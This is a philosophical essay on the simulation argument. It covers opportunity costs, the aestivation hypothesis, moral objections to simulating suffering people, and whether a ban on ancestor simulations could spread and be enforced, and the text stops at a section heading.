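Even without diminishing returns, a civilization could run ancestor simulations if many different people controlled its computers. Suppose each of the 10^13 stars in the supercluster has a different owner, every owner cares about only one thing, and just one of them cares about simulating human history. She could run 100,000 histories a second while everyone else ran none. Her neighbours couldn't buy her computer unless they offered something that let her run even more histories.

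Katsamakas expects even rich civilizations to use their resources productively while they are still growing, and might object that an owner who ran simulations would fall behind owners who invested in growth. That owner probably would if she spent everything on simulations. But suppose she spent a millionth of her income on them and reinvested the rest, slowing her growth by one part in a million. By the time her rivals were 10^20 times as rich as when they started, she would be only about 0.005 percent poorer than they were. Katsamakas also says the impact needed to justify a simulation depends on the resources it uses, which suggests that a very small project would need very little justification.

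Even a single decision-maker might divide its resources as if they belonged to many owners. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a civilization could be unsure whether its values are correct and hedge by making room for others, especially if this were easy to do. It might set aside a billionth of its computers to rerun human history, in case that history deserves to be repeated. But if value grew in proportion to resources under every set of values it considered possible, a civilization that wanted to maximize expected value would put everything into the project with the highest expected value per operation.

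### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues suggest that advanced civilizations might save their resources and stay dormant for more than a trillion years, because computation will take less energy when the universe is colder. They call this aestivation, after the dormancy of some animals in hot summers, and propose it as a reason why we see no aliens.

Their argument starts from a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer discovered. Erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy as heat:

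E = k × T × ln 2

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings. Computers can avoid most erasures by using reversible operations, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors. The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. Sandberg and colleagues expect it to cool to about 3 × 10^-30 degrees above absolute zero in 1.4 trillion years, so the same energy could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits. By their estimate, the Earth's mass alone could power more computation in that era than the whole observable universe could today.

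If Sandberg and colleagues are right, the energy needed to simulate one history now could later run up to 10^30 of them. A patient civilization would have a strong reason to postpone ancestor simulations for a very long time, but no reason to give them up for good. They suggest that, if such a late era is possible, we may be more likely to be in a history simulation run then than to be among the original ancestors. They estimate that one supercluster could supply about 10^93 bit erasures at a fairly realistic temperature. If each operation erased one bit, that would be enough for 10^56 complete histories.

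Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, dispute the physics behind that hypothesis. They argue that the resource a computer uses up is negentropy, the difference between a system's present disorder and the greatest disorder it could have. Erasing one random bit takes one bit of negentropy at any temperature. An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasure and leave the disorder in the cold object, without releasing heat into space. The universe still contains vast numbers of objects at different temperatures. Until a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up those differences, it gains nothing by waiting.

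This objection seems right, though Bennett and colleagues warn that a more realistic model of the expanding universe might undermine both sides' conclusions. The objection implies that running simulations early sacrifices much less later computation, because a bit of negentropy used now could have erased only one bit later, not 10^30. Negentropy used on a simulated history is still unavailable for anything else.

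Waiting would also be hard to sustain. Sandberg and colleagues admit that even if dormancy is rational for everyone, one unusual civilization, or a group within it, could ignore the reasons for it. They suggest that dormant civilizations would leave machines behind to stop anyone from using the resources early. Enforcement would then keep the resources unused, and opportunity cost would explain only why the civilization wanted them left unused.

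### When opportunity cost would be enough

Almost all mature civilizations could forgo ancestor simulations, even if nobody enforced a ban, because they preferred to use their computing power for other things. For this to happen, the computing power in almost every such civilization would have to belong to agents who wanted more of something else no matter how much they already had, and who preferred more of it to running even one simulated history. These agents would also need better ways to get whatever information the simulations could provide.

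These conditions are easiest to meet where a single authority controls all the computers, since one set of values determines their use. With ten trillion independent owners, every one would have to meet the conditions. A few exceptions among civilizations would matter just as much. If f_P is 0.1, and only one mature civilization in a million had diminishing returns for both uses and ran the 3 × 10^15 histories in the table, there would still be 300 million simulated histories for every real one.

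Competing uses for the computing power are therefore a much stronger reason to expect that a civilization won't run ancestor simulations if it is controlled by one AI system that maximizes a single quantity than if it is a society of people with hobbies and money to spend on them.

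## Whether creating simulated people who suffer would be wrong

A civilization with computing power to spare might still refuse to run ancestor simulations because it considered them wrong. The moral objection has four premises:

1. The people in an ancestor simulation are conscious, so they can suffer.
2. A faithful simulation of human history contains immense suffering.
3. Anyone who knowingly creates that much suffering needs a justification.
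4. None of the purposes for which simulators might run human history is a sufficient justification.

If all four are true, running a faithful ancestor simulation is wrong, even if mature civilizations would not come to believe this or could not stop people who disagreed.

### Consciousness and responsibility

The first premise is true because an ancestor simulation, by definition, has conscious inhabitants. Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that conscious simulated people matter morally as much as anyone else. In *Natural evil*, a later article on why a good God would allow disease and disaster, Dainton agrees that inflicting agony on innocent people is wrong whether their flesh is real or simulated.

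Simulators might not know that the people they create are conscious, but this would not fully excuse them. In *The real advantages of the simulation solution*, Crummett (2020) considers the possibility that our own world is a simulation whose programmers didn't realize we would be conscious. He argues that they must have known there was some chance of it, so they could still be guilty of recklessness. If simulators think there is a 10 percent chance that the 100 billion people in a complete history will be conscious, the expected number of conscious people is 10 billion.

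The second premise is hard to deny. Dainton cites an estimate that cancer kills about 80,000 children a year. If researchers ran 10,000 simulations of a century with that death rate, about 80 billion simulated children would die of cancer.

Simulators might answer that their inhabitants cause much of the suffering themselves, through war and slavery, but this defence is weak if the simulators know what to expect. The historian in the earlier example, who runs 20,000 simulations of Europe in 1914, would expect about 12,500 general wars, even though the simulated statesmen would start each one. The defence does not cover disease and earthquakes, which no inhabitant chooses. Dainton compares these to the violence in a video game, for which we hold the designers responsible.

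### Whether human history is worth running again

Bostrom doubts that creating a human race is immoral, because we tend to think our own race's existence has great ethical value. Dainton adds that human history contains immense happiness as well as immense misery, and that most people are glad to have existed. People in an ancestor simulation would feel the same about their lives, so he asks whether it might be wrong not to create them.

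Most people are glad to exist, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because it comes only from people who lived long enough to form an opinion. For most of history, close to half of all children died before adulthood. Their lives may have contained more joy than pain, but we can't infer this from what adults say about their own lives. We might also value the existence of the human race without thinking that running its history a second time would add as much value.

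The philosopher David Pearce, who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, argues against running ancestor simulations in HedWeb's *Objections*, a page of replies to his critics. He thinks the idea sounds acceptable only because the description is vague, and that it loses its appeal when we ask whether our descendants should recreate Auschwitz, slavery and witch-burning. Pearce attributes our belief that life is worthwhile partly to status quo bias and partly to inherited temperament. He points out that we care for sick children but don't set out to create more of them, and that nobody would choose to recreate their last toothache.

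The toothache example proves little, since someone who would refuse to repeat a toothache might still repeat the whole year in which she had it. A list of atrocities likewise leaves out what made the lives around them worth living. The example of sick children is more persuasive, because most people think that a sick child's life is worth living and that it would still be wrong to make a healthy child sick.

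### People who would not otherwise exist

We usually say that an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. But a woman who dies of plague in a simulated 1349 would never have existed without the simulation. If her life was worth living, creating her did not make her worse off, so it is unclear whom the simulators have wronged.

Derek Parfit illustrates the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a baby now, which gives the child a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child with better prospects. Waiting would not have given her actual child a better life, because he would never have existed, yet most people think she had a reason to wait. Parfit suggests that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than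 those who would have lived instead. By this principle, simulators who could create either plague victims or an equal number of healthier people should create the healthier people, even though the plague victims would have no complaint about being created.

The non-identity problem therefore doesn't show that ancestor simulations are harmless. It also doesn't justify creating lives that are not worth living. If a simulated infant lives for three days in continuous pain, it would have been better for her never to have lived, and on almost every moral view that is a reason not to create her.

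Many people also believe in an asymmetry between happy and miserable lives. On this view, a couple have a strong reason not to have a child they know would only suffer, but they have no duty to have a child they expect to be happy, and they wrong nobody if they decide against it. This contradicts Dainton's suggestion that it might be wrong not to run ancestor simulations.

The asymmetry might also make it wrong to run ancestor simulations. Suppose that 1 percent of the 100 billion people in a complete history have lives that are not worth living. If the 99 billion good lives provide no reason to run the simulation, the billion bad ones make running it wrong. But by the same reasoning, it would be wrong for humanity to continue, because some future children will always have miserable lives. A defender of the asymmetry can avoid this conclusion by saying that happy lives can make up for miserable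 ones, even though nobody has a duty to create happy lives. On this weaker version, simulating a history that was good overall could be permissible.

### What different moral theories conclude

Total utilitarians think the right action is the one that produces the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. If human history contains more happiness than suffering, they would rather simulate it than leave a computer idle. But on their view the simulation would almost certainly be wrong, because the same computer could simulate happier lives. Pearce likewise asks why anyone would recreate our world when they could simulate paradises.

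Yet total utilitarianism could also justify terrible simulations. Bostrom estimated that a century's delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster would prevent about 10^38 potential lives. A study that reduced the chance of such a delay by one part in 10^20 would add 10^18 lives on average, ten million times the number of people who have ever lived. If the study needed conscious subjects, a total utilitarian would run it even if all of them were miserable. The fourth premise is therefore false on this view when the stakes are high enough and unconscious models cannot provide the same knowledge.

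Suffering-focused views give suffering more weight than happiness:

value = happiness − k × suffering

If human history contains three units of happiness for every unit of suffering, it is good overall if a unit of suffering counts for less than three units of happiness, and bad overall if it counts for more. On the strictest views, no amount of happiness can make up for torture, so any faithful simulation of human history would be bad because it would include torture. Even on these views, a simulation could be permissible if it prevented more suffering of this kind than it caused.

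Antinatalists think it is wrong to create people. David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives someone. Never existing then has an advantage over any life that contains pain, and no disadvantage. By this argument, it would be wrong to create even a paradise whose inhabitants each had one toothache. Someone who accepts the argument needs no separate one against ancestor simulations, but most people reject it because it implies that having children is also wrong.

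Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means. A patient uses her doctor as a means to recover, but not merely as a means, because he has agreed to help and can pursue his own aims. A historian who watches a simulated child die to improve an estimate gives the child's aims no weight. Kantians can object to this without claiming that the historian made the child worse off, so the non-identity problem doesn't undermine their objection. They have less reason to object to someone who simulates the dead to give them more life, since that person acts at least partly for the sake of those simulated.

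### Suffering that simulators could have prevented

Someone's life can be worth living even if other people wronged her. A simulated girl might be happy until she is seven, then develop leukaemia and die after two painful years. Her seven good years may be enough to make her glad she existed. But the simulators could have corrected the first diseased cell, and her being glad she existed does not justify their leaving it alone.

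The non-identity problem does not excuse the simulators here, because the girl already exists when the disease begins and would have been better off without it. A doctor who withheld treatment could not excuse himself by saying that his patient enjoyed being alive. Curing the girl would change which people were born later, but people who never exist are not wronged by that.

Decisions made before anyone exists are different. Dainton notes that elephants, which rarely get cancer, have twenty copies of a gene that suppresses tumours, while humans have one. If simulators had given humans twenty copies from the start, history would soon have contained different people. The girl with leukaemia could not say that this design would have been better for her, because with it she would not have been born. She could still complain that the simulators watched her become ill and did nothing.

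Almost all parents accept some risk that their child will become seriously ill, and they can defend this by saying that they cannot have a child without it. Simulators can't use this defence because they can stop an illness after it begins, and so they need a reason to let it continue.

This distinction also explains how Dainton can doubt that running an ancestor simulation is wrong and still suggest that, if we live in one, its makers are to blame for our diseases. Both views could be true if it was permissible to create us but wrong to leave the diseases in.

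A simulator might reply that her purpose requires the suffering. For example, a historian who simulates a plague to study how it changed wages can't cure everyone who catches it. She would then have to show that the knowledge is important enough to justify those deaths, which is much harder than showing that the victims' lives were worth living.

### Lesser value and deception

Dainton discusses two further objections. One is the objection from lesser value, which holds that a simulated life is worth less than a real life that feels the same, and that it is wrong to impose on others an inferior life that we would avoid ourselves.

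He replies that a life can have less value and still be worth living. He also doubts that simulated lives have less value if people share a world and make their own decisions. Their bodies and surroundings are not made of matter in the usual way, but they cannot detect this, and he sees no reason for it to make their lives much less worthwhile. The objection is stronger against solitary, scripted lives like those in Nozick's experience machine, but researchers would have no use for such lives because they want to know what people choose.

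The deception objection is more serious. The inhabitants of an ancestor simulation believe their world is not simulated, and the simulators deliberately keep them from finding out. Simulating a complete history would mean deceiving billions of people over thousands of years of simulated time. Dainton thinks simulators might reasonably conclude that the gift of existence outweighs this wrong, but they might also decide it doesn't.

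In his later article, he argues that people in a shared simulation are not deceived about much. They would be right about ordinary things like their tables and friends, though wrong about what ultimately sustains them. A woman who believes there is a table across the room is right, because other people can see it too and the computer keeps a record of it when nobody is looking. He credits Chalmers with the point that a world can depend on a machine and still be a world.

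The simulated people would also be mistaken about who has power over them, which matters more. Bostrom suggests that if someone noticed an anomaly, the simulators could edit her brain, or go back a few seconds and run events differently. Editing a person's mind to stop her from learning the truth is worse than leaving her with a false belief. Simulators could avoid such editing by making their worlds consistent enough that nobody noticed an anomaly, or by accepting that some people would find out.

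Dainton thinks a short voluntary visit to a simulation escapes the deception objection. He imagines someone in the twenty-second century, worn out by work, who spends two days in England during the Napoleonic Wars and forgets who she is while she is there. She believes something false, but she chose the delusion, and it is brief and harmless.

His reasoning seems right as long as the visitor is the only conscious person in the simulation. But she cannot ask to leave, because she doesn't know that she is visiting, so she would have to set limits beforehand, for example by having the program wake her if she is in severe pain. Her consent also doesn't cover any other conscious person the simulators create, such as an innkeeper for her to meet.

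### The comparison with research on people

Ancestor simulations run for research would be experiments on people, and rules for those already exist. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Dilemmas of Experimenting on People* (1997), the trial of 23 Nazi doctors and scientists for experiments on concentration-camp inmates led to the Nuremberg Code, whose first line makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential". *Fifty Years Later*, an article on the code's significance, quotes two more of its rules. Subjects must be free to end an experiment if they feel unable to continue, and the scientist must be prepared to stop if continuing is likely to injure, disable or kill them.

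A faithful ancestor simulation breaks all three rules. The people in it haven't consented, they can't choose to leave because they don't know they are in an experiment, and the experiment continues even though all of them will die.

The comparison with human experiments is imperfect because nobody can consent to being created. If that made creating people wrong, it would be wrong to have children. But once a simulated person exists, the simulators could in principle ask whether she wants to take part. They don't ask because that would spoil the experiment. When researchers study infants, who cannot consent, the rules generally require a parent or guardian to agree for them and strictly limit the risk. Simulated people have no guardian except the simulators, who have an interest in continuing the experiment.

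Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, treats the vulnerability of simulated minds as a problem of institutional design more than of individual ethics. He expects competing institutions to protect these minds better than a single central authority would.

Researchers who expose people to risk also have to show that the benefits are worth it. In *Historical Simulations*, Jenkins (2006) predicts that a future society will be able to overcome any ethical and legal obstacles to realistic simulations of history. The uses Jenkins lists include "reflective nostalgia" and backing up civilization in dangerous times. Nostalgia could hardly justify making simulated people suffer through a plague. Preserving a civilization might justify a great deal, but a backup can stay in storage until it is needed, so no one has to live through it.

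Rules for research on animals may fit better, since animals cannot consent either. Scientists try to follow the "3Rs": replace animals with other methods, reduce the number they use, and refine procedures to cause less pain. *We are the Earthworms! Aliens Using 3R on Humans* describes interviews in which people who work in animal research considered aliens who follow these principles when experimenting on humans. One participant suggested that researchers who share no language with their subjects could still look for signs that the subjects agree or object.

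Simulators could detect and relieve their subjects' suffering far better than people who work with mice can. Bostrom expects simulators to be able to track the detailed beliefs of everyone in the simulation. They could therefore detect when someone desperately wanted her suffering to end, move her somewhere better and leave a shadow person in her place. This would give her something close to a right to withdraw, even though she had never consented.

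Running fewer simulations would also greatly reduce the suffering. If a historian asked for 10,000 runs instead of 100, a hundred times as many people would suffer, but the estimate would be only ten times as precise. An ethics board might approve the first hundred runs and reject the rest.

### Removing, skipping or making up for the suffering

Simulators who accept these criticisms could try to simulate a less painful history. Dainton asks whether carefully chosen starting conditions would be enough to produce a world that resembles ours but contains much less suffering from natural causes, or whether it would take slightly different laws of nature or occasional hidden interventions. He adds that the makers of our own world might be running it to find out.

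How much removing suffering would reduce a simulation's fidelity depends on what the simulators want to study. A study of the diplomatic crisis of 1914 would lose little if they cured every child with cancer that summer. But over a century, the cured children would have descendants, and the simulated population would differ more and more from the real one. A study of medieval Europe would lose much more if they removed the plague, because the Black Death killed at least a third of the population and changed wages for generations. If simulators wanted to bring back a dead person, removing the worst events from that person's life would produce someone with a different past.

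Another compromise is to leave out the suffering and give simulated people false memories of it. Bostrom imagines a far-fetched extreme in which nobody has ever suffered. He notes that we could take this idea seriously only while we were not suffering. Simulators might instead omit only the worst 1 percent of a 50-year life, about six months in total.

Giving people false memories of suffering preserves their biographies but leaves gaps in their behaviour. If a soldier has an amputation without anaesthetic, the surgeon must still see him struggle, so an unconscious model has to take his place for an hour. The simulation's accuracy then depends on that model in the situations where people behave least predictably. False memories can also hurt. A mother who wrongly remembers watching her son die will grieve as if she had, and the simulators will have added to their deception of her.

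Simulators could give people a good life after death without making the simulated history less accurate, because the afterlife would begin once a person had left that history. Infants who died could grow up, and people whose lives in the simulation were terrible could have lives that were good overall. If everyone lived for 50 years in the simulation and 500 years afterwards, each history would take eleven times as much computation, and a planet-sized computer could run about 9,000 histories a second instead of 100,000.

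But making up for an injury doesn't make it permissible to cause it. A man who breaks a stranger's arm for an experiment has wronged her, even if he then gives her a fortune that leaves her better off. Simulators could explain in the afterlife what they had done, as psychologists debrief volunteers they have deceived, and ask whether the simulated people forgave them. Some would refuse, and it would be too late to leave them out of the simulation.

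### On which views the objection succeeds

The table compares a faithful simulation of history, run for research, with one in which the simulators prevent the worst suffering and give everyone a good afterlife.

| Moral view | Faithful history | Gentler history |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | Wrong if the computers could do more good, as they almost always could | Wrong for the same reason, though the loss is smaller |
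| Asymmetry, if happy lives cannot make up for miserable ones | Wrong | Permissible if no life is miserable overall |
| Suffering-focused | Wrong unless it prevents worse suffering or happiness sufficiently outweighs it | Depends on how much suffering remains |
| Antinatalist | Wrong | Wrong |
| Kantian | Wrong | Disputed, because of the deception |

The objection is strong against simulations that reproduce history faithfully. Someone can reject antinatalism, think most human lives are worth living, and still conclude that it would be wrong for simulators to let a child die of a disease they could cure just to make an estimate more precise. The main exception is research that has enormous stakes and needs conscious subjects. Total utilitarians would allow such research, but Kantians would not.

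The moral objection is much weaker against simulations of histories with less suffering, which could still be ancestor simulations under Bostrom's looser wording. A civilization with demanding moral standards could run billions of them. If every simulator prevented agony, anyone in agony would know that she was not in a simulation, but people who had never experienced agony could not tell whether they were in one.

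## Whether a prohibition would spread and hold

According to Bostrom, even if running ancestor simulations is wrong, this makes the second alternative true only if almost all mature civilizations come to believe it is wrong and almost all can enforce a ban.

Even a few exceptions to either requirement could produce many simulated histories. If 99.9 percent of mature civilizations came to hold the belief, and 99.9 percent of those could enforce a ban, about one in 500 would have no effective ban. If each civilization without an effective ban ran simulations on one planet-sized computer for a year, and f_P is 0.1 as before, there would be about 600 million simulated histories for every real one.

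Within a single civilization, agreement and enforcement can partly substitute for each other. If nobody wants to run ancestor simulations, the civilization doesn't need to enforce a ban, and if one ruler has complete control, only that ruler has to be convinced. But suppose ten billion citizens each own a powerful enough computer and nobody supervises them. There would be at least an even chance that none of them ever runs a simulation only if each had less than about a one in 14 billion chance of doing so.

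### Three routes to the same belief

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, concludes that even under favourable conditions, most people with power are unlikely to eventually agree on what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. That agreement would have to be precise enough to achieve most of the value the future could have. A ban on one practice requires much less agreement, since two civilizations that disagree completely about the ideal future could still agree not to give children the plague.

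Civilizations might agree on a prohibition if there are moral truths that any competent reasoner can discover. Superintelligent advisers would help, since many moral disagreements come from factual mistakes or bad reasoning. But people who discover a moral truth may not act on it. Forethought argues that if morality is objective, the correct view could be so far from what people already want that most would find it alien. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is wrong is enough to make someone averse to it. If it is enough, people who enjoy simulations have a reason to avoid learning that simulations are wrong. If it isn't, they can accept that conclusion and continue anyway, like people who believe they should give more to charity but don't.

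Similar pressures might also produce similar values in different civilizations. According to the World Values Survey, which Forethought cites, societies tend to move from traditional towards secular values as they industrialize, and to put more weight on self-expression as they come to depend on knowledge work. Perhaps societies with liberal values do better economically. Other civilizations might go through the same stages and come to care about more kinds of beings. But this pressure could disappear once AI does all the work and people's labour has no economic value.

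Some past agreement also came from direct pressure. Britain pushed many countries to abolish slavery, and the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Civilizations that never meet cannot pressure one another this way.

The victims of a practice often create the pressure to ban it. Forethought points out that much progress against discrimination came from groups that protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens can't do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Simulated people could organize as well as we can, but they don't know that there are simulators to protest against. Simulators who noticed a protest could also edit it out of the simulation.

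Altruists could eventually own most of a civilization's wealth, because people who want to help others in the distant future have more reason to save than people who want to enjoy their money now. But a patient person who wants to simulate history could save just as well, and the important decisions might come before the altruists have had time to grow rich.

The remaining route starts from a concern that civilizations may already share. Almost all humans think causing suffering needs a justification, and other species that evolved to feel pain might agree. Long reflection could then lead them all to condemn ancestor simulations. Forethought replies that people have reflected so little that their present agreement is weak evidence about where reflection leads. Two people who set out from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far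 apart after 100 miles.

People would also have to agree on how to reflect, including how much to trust their intuitions and how to resolve conflicts among them. Many might not want to act on the conclusions. Forethought compares these people to politicians, who choose advisers who roughly share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is mistaken.

Concern about suffering seems more likely to rule out the worst simulations than all of them. Dainton finds it quite conceivable that our descendants would never create worlds of perpetual, pointless torment, but he doubts that moral scruples would stop them from simulating human history. Moral objections would make the second alternative true only if civilizations rejected even the gentler histories, and people who care about suffering can disagree about those.

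### Abstaining without agreement

A majority might ban ancestor simulations without thinking much about ethics. Forethought warns that majority rule can eliminate things that a minority values highly and most people don't value at all. Historical simulation could easily be one of those things, though a majority that doesn't care about simulations may not care about preventing them either.

People who object could also pay others to stop. If a few owners cared a great deal about simulated people and the enthusiasts wanted their simulations only mildly, both sides could gain from a deal. Forethought expects that even a minority could greatly improve the lives of digital beings through such bargains, as long as the improvements were cheap. But the cheapest deal might be to keep running ancestor simulations and remove the suffering from them, which would leave the enthusiasts with most of what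 they wanted.

Bargaining also makes extortion possible. Someone with no interest in history could threaten to simulate a thousand plagues unless the objectors paid. Forethought is not sure that a legal system able to prevent such threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone.

### What people think now

Some philosophers already want a ban on artificial minds that could suffer. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He feared an explosion of suffering in machines. He wanted researchers to refine the rule as they learned more about consciousness, which might mean ending it early or extending it. The moratorium would cover ancestor simulations, but it would probably end before anyone could run them.

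In November and December 2024, the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey asked a nationally representative sample of 1,099 American adults about a ban on developing sentient AI. Of those with an opinion, 66 percent agreed at least somewhat with the ban, up from 58 percent in 2021 and 62 percent in 2023 (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes the proposal as a global ban and gives a higher figure for 2023, 70 percent. The institute surveyed people twice that year, which may explain the difference. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, mentions another round in 2025 but gives no results.

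When Pauketat and colleagues asked the same questions of 1,510 Americans recruited through the website Prolific, support was lower, at 57 percent. The Prolific participants were more educated, more liberal and more familiar with AI than the national sample, but these differences did not reliably explain the gap in attitudes.

Support for a ban may have little to do with concern for the machines. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 71 percent of respondents in 2023 also supported a global ban on AI-enhanced humans, and 72 percent supported a ban on robot-human hybrids. Enhancing someone who already exists does not create a new victim, so much of the support for all three bans may come from general unease about AI. In the same survey, 59 percent opposed uploading human minds to computers, which is closer to what an ancestor simulation involves. Majorities of this size could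 pass a law, but many people outside them might want to break it.

### Dainton's three doubts

Dainton considers a ban with a selfish motive. People in the future will know the simulation argument, and as long as others are free to create lifelike simulations of the past, nobody can rule out being in one. They might ban such simulations to be more confident that their own lives are real. He doubts they would, for three reasons that apply differently to a ban with a moral motive.

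He expects popular demand to defeat a ban. People will get used to lifelike simulations as entertainment and want better ones, as computer game players do now, and a ban would be unpopular with the public and powerful companies. A ban on moral grounds could avoid much of this opposition by allowing voluntary visits to worlds with unconscious characters. Some historians and mourners would still oppose it, as would visitors who wanted conscious company.

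Dainton also thinks the ban would come too late, because most people won't take the simulation argument seriously until they have tried an immersive trip to the past, and by then there will have been billions of trips. This would defeat the purpose of a selfish ban, but a moral ban could still prevent later suffering. The early trips would also hardly affect the second alternative. A billion one-day visits contain about 2.7 million years of experience, less than a millionth of what all of human history contains, and visitors who use their own brains are not in ancestor simulations. A delay would matter much more after a civilization had built planet-sized computers, because one of them could run 100,000 complete histories in a second.

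Dainton's last doubt is that nobody could be confident the ban would hold. To reassure people about their own lives, it would have to continue indefinitely, and a later generation might repeal it or fail to enforce it. Dainton thinks people would not give up the benefits of simulation for so little protection. People who supported the ban on moral grounds would have less reason to abandon it, since a ban that lasted 1,000 years would spare 1,000 years' worth of victims even if it then collapsed. But a temporary ban would not be enough to make the second alternative true.

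### Cloning and gene editing

Bans on human cloning also concern a new way of creating people. In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Dozens of countries then outlawed cloning human babies, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but never offered proof. Almost 30 years after Dolly, there is no confirmed case of a cloned human being.

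The record on human cloning is evidence that a widely shared prohibition can hold for decades without a world government, even with legal gaps such as the lack of a US federal ban on reproductive cloning. But cloning was difficult and dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb to result from 277 attempts, and anyone who wanted to clone a person would need egg donors, surrogate mothers and a skilled team. Few people want a clone anyway. The difficulty may have prevented more cloning than the laws did, whereas a mature civilization would find ancestor simulations easy.

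Gene editing is a less encouraging example. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Three years earlier, the organizers of an international summit had said it would be irresponsible to do this until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad public agreement. Chinese guidelines also prohibited it. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison, but by then a third child with edited genes had been born.

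One determined scientist with a small team could therefore do what almost everyone in his field opposed. The punishment may have deterred others, but it came only after three children had been born. One second of simulation on a planet-sized computer would produce about 10^16 people, so a ban on ancestor simulations would have to prevent the first serious violation, not just punish it.

### What would make a ban hold

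A singleton, meaning a single decision-making authority at the highest level, such as a world government or an AI system, could enforce a ban on ancestor simulations everywhere it reaches. A company could not avoid the ban by moving its simulations to a more permissive country. A singleton that could protect itself and keep its aims from changing could also make the ban permanent, and it could leave people free in most other respects.

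A singleton would enforce a ban only if it wanted one. Forethought argues that when few people hold power, the correct moral view is less likely to be represented among them. Its essay disputes the view, held by some readers of earlier drafts, that even a global dictator would probably work out what is valuable and pursue it. If every mature civilization had a singleton and only half of the singletons objected to ancestor simulations, half of the civilizations would have perfect bans. In the rest, nobody could stop the ruler from running as many simulations as it liked.

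The authority would also have to monitor computers. How difficult this is depends on how small a dangerous computer can be. Bostrom cites a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for a computer the size of a sugar cube that performs 10^21 instructions per second, not counting its cooling and power supply. If each instruction counts as one operation, running one complete history of 10^37 operations would take:

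10^37 / 10^21 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

A citizen with a few of these could do little harm. But a cube of them 100 metres on each side would contain about a trillion and could simulate an entire history in under three hours, or about 3,000 a year. An authority could find a machine that size by its power demand and waste heat. But if the far more powerful brain-sized computers that Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard imagine are possible, inspectors would have to watch every device in the civilization.

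Inspectors would have to find the computers and also determine what they are running. Without something like Yudkowsky's nonperson predicate, inspectors could not always distinguish a conscious population from an unconscious model. The ban could cover every detailed model of a human mind, but it would then also end a lot of harmless research and be harder to defend.

### Rules for distant settlements

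Distance makes enforcement after the fact almost useless. If a settlement 1,000 light years away broke the ban, the authority would not find out for 1,000 years, and any response would take at least another 1,000 to arrive. In that time, one planet-sized computer could simulate about 6 × 10^15 complete histories. The authority would need to put the rule and the means of enforcing it in place before the settlers left, for example by building the prohibition into the machines that construct their computers.

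Forethought suggests that superintelligence could make unbreakable contracts, so settlers might use one to bind themselves to a ban in exchange for permission to leave. It also warns that competition among groups, rather than anyone's choice, could determine the future. Such competition would not necessarily favour simulators, since running old histories does not help anyone settle new stars, but it could weaken a ban if enforcing it slowed settlement.

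Enforcement would have to be extremely reliable. If a civilization settled the 10^13 stars of the Virgo Supercluster and the ban could fail independently at each, the chance of failure at any one star would have to be below about one in 14 trillion for the ban to have an even chance of holding everywhere. No human institution is that reliable. Identical machines that check their instructions against one another might be, but they would also carry any mistake in the original rule to every settlement. If the rule defined consciousness too narrowly, every settlement could run conscious simulations without breaking it.

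### Reach, completeness and duration

A moral prohibition could permanently stop almost every agent in one civilization from running ancestor simulations if a singleton adopted it before the civilization built enormous computers or spread to other stars. Without a singleton, it would be hard to stop everyone, because moral disapproval has never eliminated every offender and a single simulator could be enough to defeat the prohibition. The prohibition would also be harder to maintain, since every independent group and every generation would have to keep it.

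Whether a ban could reach almost every civilization depends on how many there are. Suppose a mature civilization has a 50 percent chance of becoming a singleton in time, a singleton has a 50 percent chance of objecting even to gentler histories, and a ban has an 80 percent chance of lasting. These invented figures give a 20 percent chance of a permanent ban:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2

Suppose each mature civilization has a 20% chance of banning ancestor simulations. If only one civilization ever matures, there is a substantial chance that the second alternative is true. If 1,000 civilizations develop independently, the chance that all of them have such a ban is 0.2^1000, or about 10^-699.

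A common cause could raise that chance, but it would have to produce both the belief and the means of enforcing it. Moral truths that motivate everyone who understands them might explain the belief, but not why power became concentrated in nearly every civilization in time to stop the people who did not yet understand them.

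## Fear of being shut down as a reason to abstain

A moral ban has to restrain people who would gain by breaking it. Those people might restrain themselves if running ancestor simulations put their own lives in danger. The argument that it would has four steps:

1. A civilization about to run many ancestor simulations has strong evidence that civilizations like it do so, and therefore that it is probably in one.
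2. If it is, its simulations will draw on the same computer in base reality that runs its own world.
3. The simplest way for the operators of that computer to avoid the expense is to shut down any world that starts simulations of its own.
4. Starting ancestor simulations is therefore dangerous.

Any civilization could follow this reasoning, whatever its history or morals, so it might be the common cause that the second alternative requires. Bostrom noted in 2003 that if operators tend to end simulations before the inhabitants reach maturity, our best hope is that the second alternative is true, because we would then avoid both early extinction and termination.

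### What a simulation inside a simulation costs

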